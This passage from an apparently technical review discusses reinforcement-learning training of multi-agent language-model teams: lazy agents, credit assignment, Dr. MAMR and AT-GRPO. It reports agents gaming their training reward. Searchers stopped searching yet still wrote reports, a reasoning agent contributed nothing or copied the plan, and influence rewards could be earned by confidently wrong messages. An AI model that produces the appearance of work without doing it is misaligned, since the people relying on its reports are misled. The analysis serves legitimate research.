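With only the final-answer reward, the searchers stopped searching. They made no searches in 20,000 test runs, though they still wrote reports in almost all of them. This version also lacked the small search bonus that the teacher received in its own training, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't train searchers. It shows only that rewarding final answers wasn't enough in this system.

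The teacher's quality clearly matters, since an untrained teacher worked no better than no direct signal. The hierarchy's contribution is less clear. The teacher scored 36.1% in its own simpler workflow, 2.6 points below the full team, but the full team could take up to 12 steps instead of five and made nearly twice as many searches. Sun and colleagues also evaluated one training run per version, so their error margins don't cover differences between runs.

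### When one agent stops contributing

In several of these systems, the team learned to do without some of its agents. In serial collapse, the orchestrator stops calling its sub-agents. In MultiAgent-OPD's failed version, the leader kept assigning work but the searchers stopped doing it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, call the second kind of failure *lazy agents*. They studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on math problems. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or copied the plan, and the planner did nearly all the work.

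An agent's influence was measured by hiding its message from the model and checking how much the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first, then fell almost to zero. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the trained system scored 74.4%, slightly below the untrained system's 75.0%.

They trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns $T$ in the conversation. If a two-turn conversation and an eight-turn one both reach the right answer, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/8 in the long one, so the short one's turns are reinforced four times as strongly. An agent that contributes nothing tends to shorten the conversation, so training reinforces this behaviour.

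This explanation is incomplete, though, because the same formula should also give turns in a short failed conversation four times the penalty. The bias therefore favours short conversations only when they succeed, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it favours them in both cases.

Their method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by $T$ and adds a reward for messages that influence what follows. Estimates of influence from a single conversation are noisy, so it averages them over similar messages across attempts. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it when this makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

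| System, 7-billion-parameter model | Average over seven mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 55.1% |
| ReMA | 52.0% |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4% |

On OlympiadBench, one of the harder tests, restoring the division by $T$ lowered Dr. MAMR's score from 52.3% to 47.9%, and removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.3%. Dropping the division and adding the influence reward therefore both seem to help. But a confidently wrong message can also change everything that follows and so earn a high influence reward, which the final-answer reward has to correct for.

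### Separate policies for each role

When agents share weights, an update that improves searching can also change how the orchestrator delegates. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can train either one shared model or a separate model for each role. Each separate model has its own processors and its own program for updating weights.

Their algorithm, AT-GRPO, also corrects an unfair comparison in plain GRPO. Attempts at the same question soon diverge, so by the second turn two agents in the same role may be answering different prompts. AT-GRPO samples four possible responses from each agent at each turn, compares them with one another, and continues from the best. Agent $i$'s reward at turn $t$ is

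$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}}_t + r^{\text{loc}}_{t,i}$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in the experiments. In a team that writes and tests code, the team reward depends on whether the program passes a trusted set of tests. The tester's local reward depends on whether a known correct program passes the tests it wrote. The tester can therefore earn credit even if the programmer fails. This works only when engineers can check each role's work separately, which is harder for a web searcher than for a tester.

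On long planning tasks, a single trained agent reached between 14% and 47% accuracy, while the team reached between 96% and 99.5%. The two setups differed in several ways, including the number of agents, the rewards and the sampling. Zhao and colleagues found that separate models worked better for some tasks and shared models for others, so separate policies aren't always worth the extra memory and computation.

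### Comparing the regimes

| | Orchestrator only | Joint training | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Sub-agents stay fixed, but the orchestrator may stop delegating | Both levels change, and either may stop contributing | Both levels change, but one role's update leaves the others' weights alone |
| Credit assignment | Only the orchestrator's decisions need credit | Good results have needed a judge or a teacher for the sub-agents | Local rewards work well if each role has a result to check |
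| Cost | Lowest, though sub-agents still have to run | One model to update if roles share weights, plus any judge or teacher | A model to store and update for each role |
| Central control | The trainer needs only the sub-agents' outputs | The trainer needs every agent's text | Updates can be separate, but agents still need a common reward |

Training only the orchestrator is the safest starting point when the sub-agents are already competent or engineers can't change them. Joint training makes more sense when poor sub-agents limit the team, but the evidence suggests that giving every agent the same reward isn't enough. Only the LEAD-RL experiments compare the two approaches directly, and their results differed by less than a point until the sub-agents' credit was filtered.

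All of these systems use some central control during training. ReMA, LEAD-RL and MultiAgent-OPD use the same weights for every role. Dr. MAS can use separate weights, but a single training program collects all the attempts and schedules the models on shared processors. Stronger-MAS comes closest to independent learners because each model can be updated separately, but a central router distributes the data and every agent receives the team's reward.

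These systems are at most partly decentralised, and only in execution. Sub-agents work in separate contexts and don't need one another's full histories, but they depend on the orchestrator to assign tasks and combine their reports. Training only the orchestrator requires the narrowest interface between levels. The orchestrator can learn from the text a sub-agent produces without access to the sub-agent's weights, gradients or reasoning, much as a TAG manager learns from what its workers send up, but the sub-agent itself doesn't learn.
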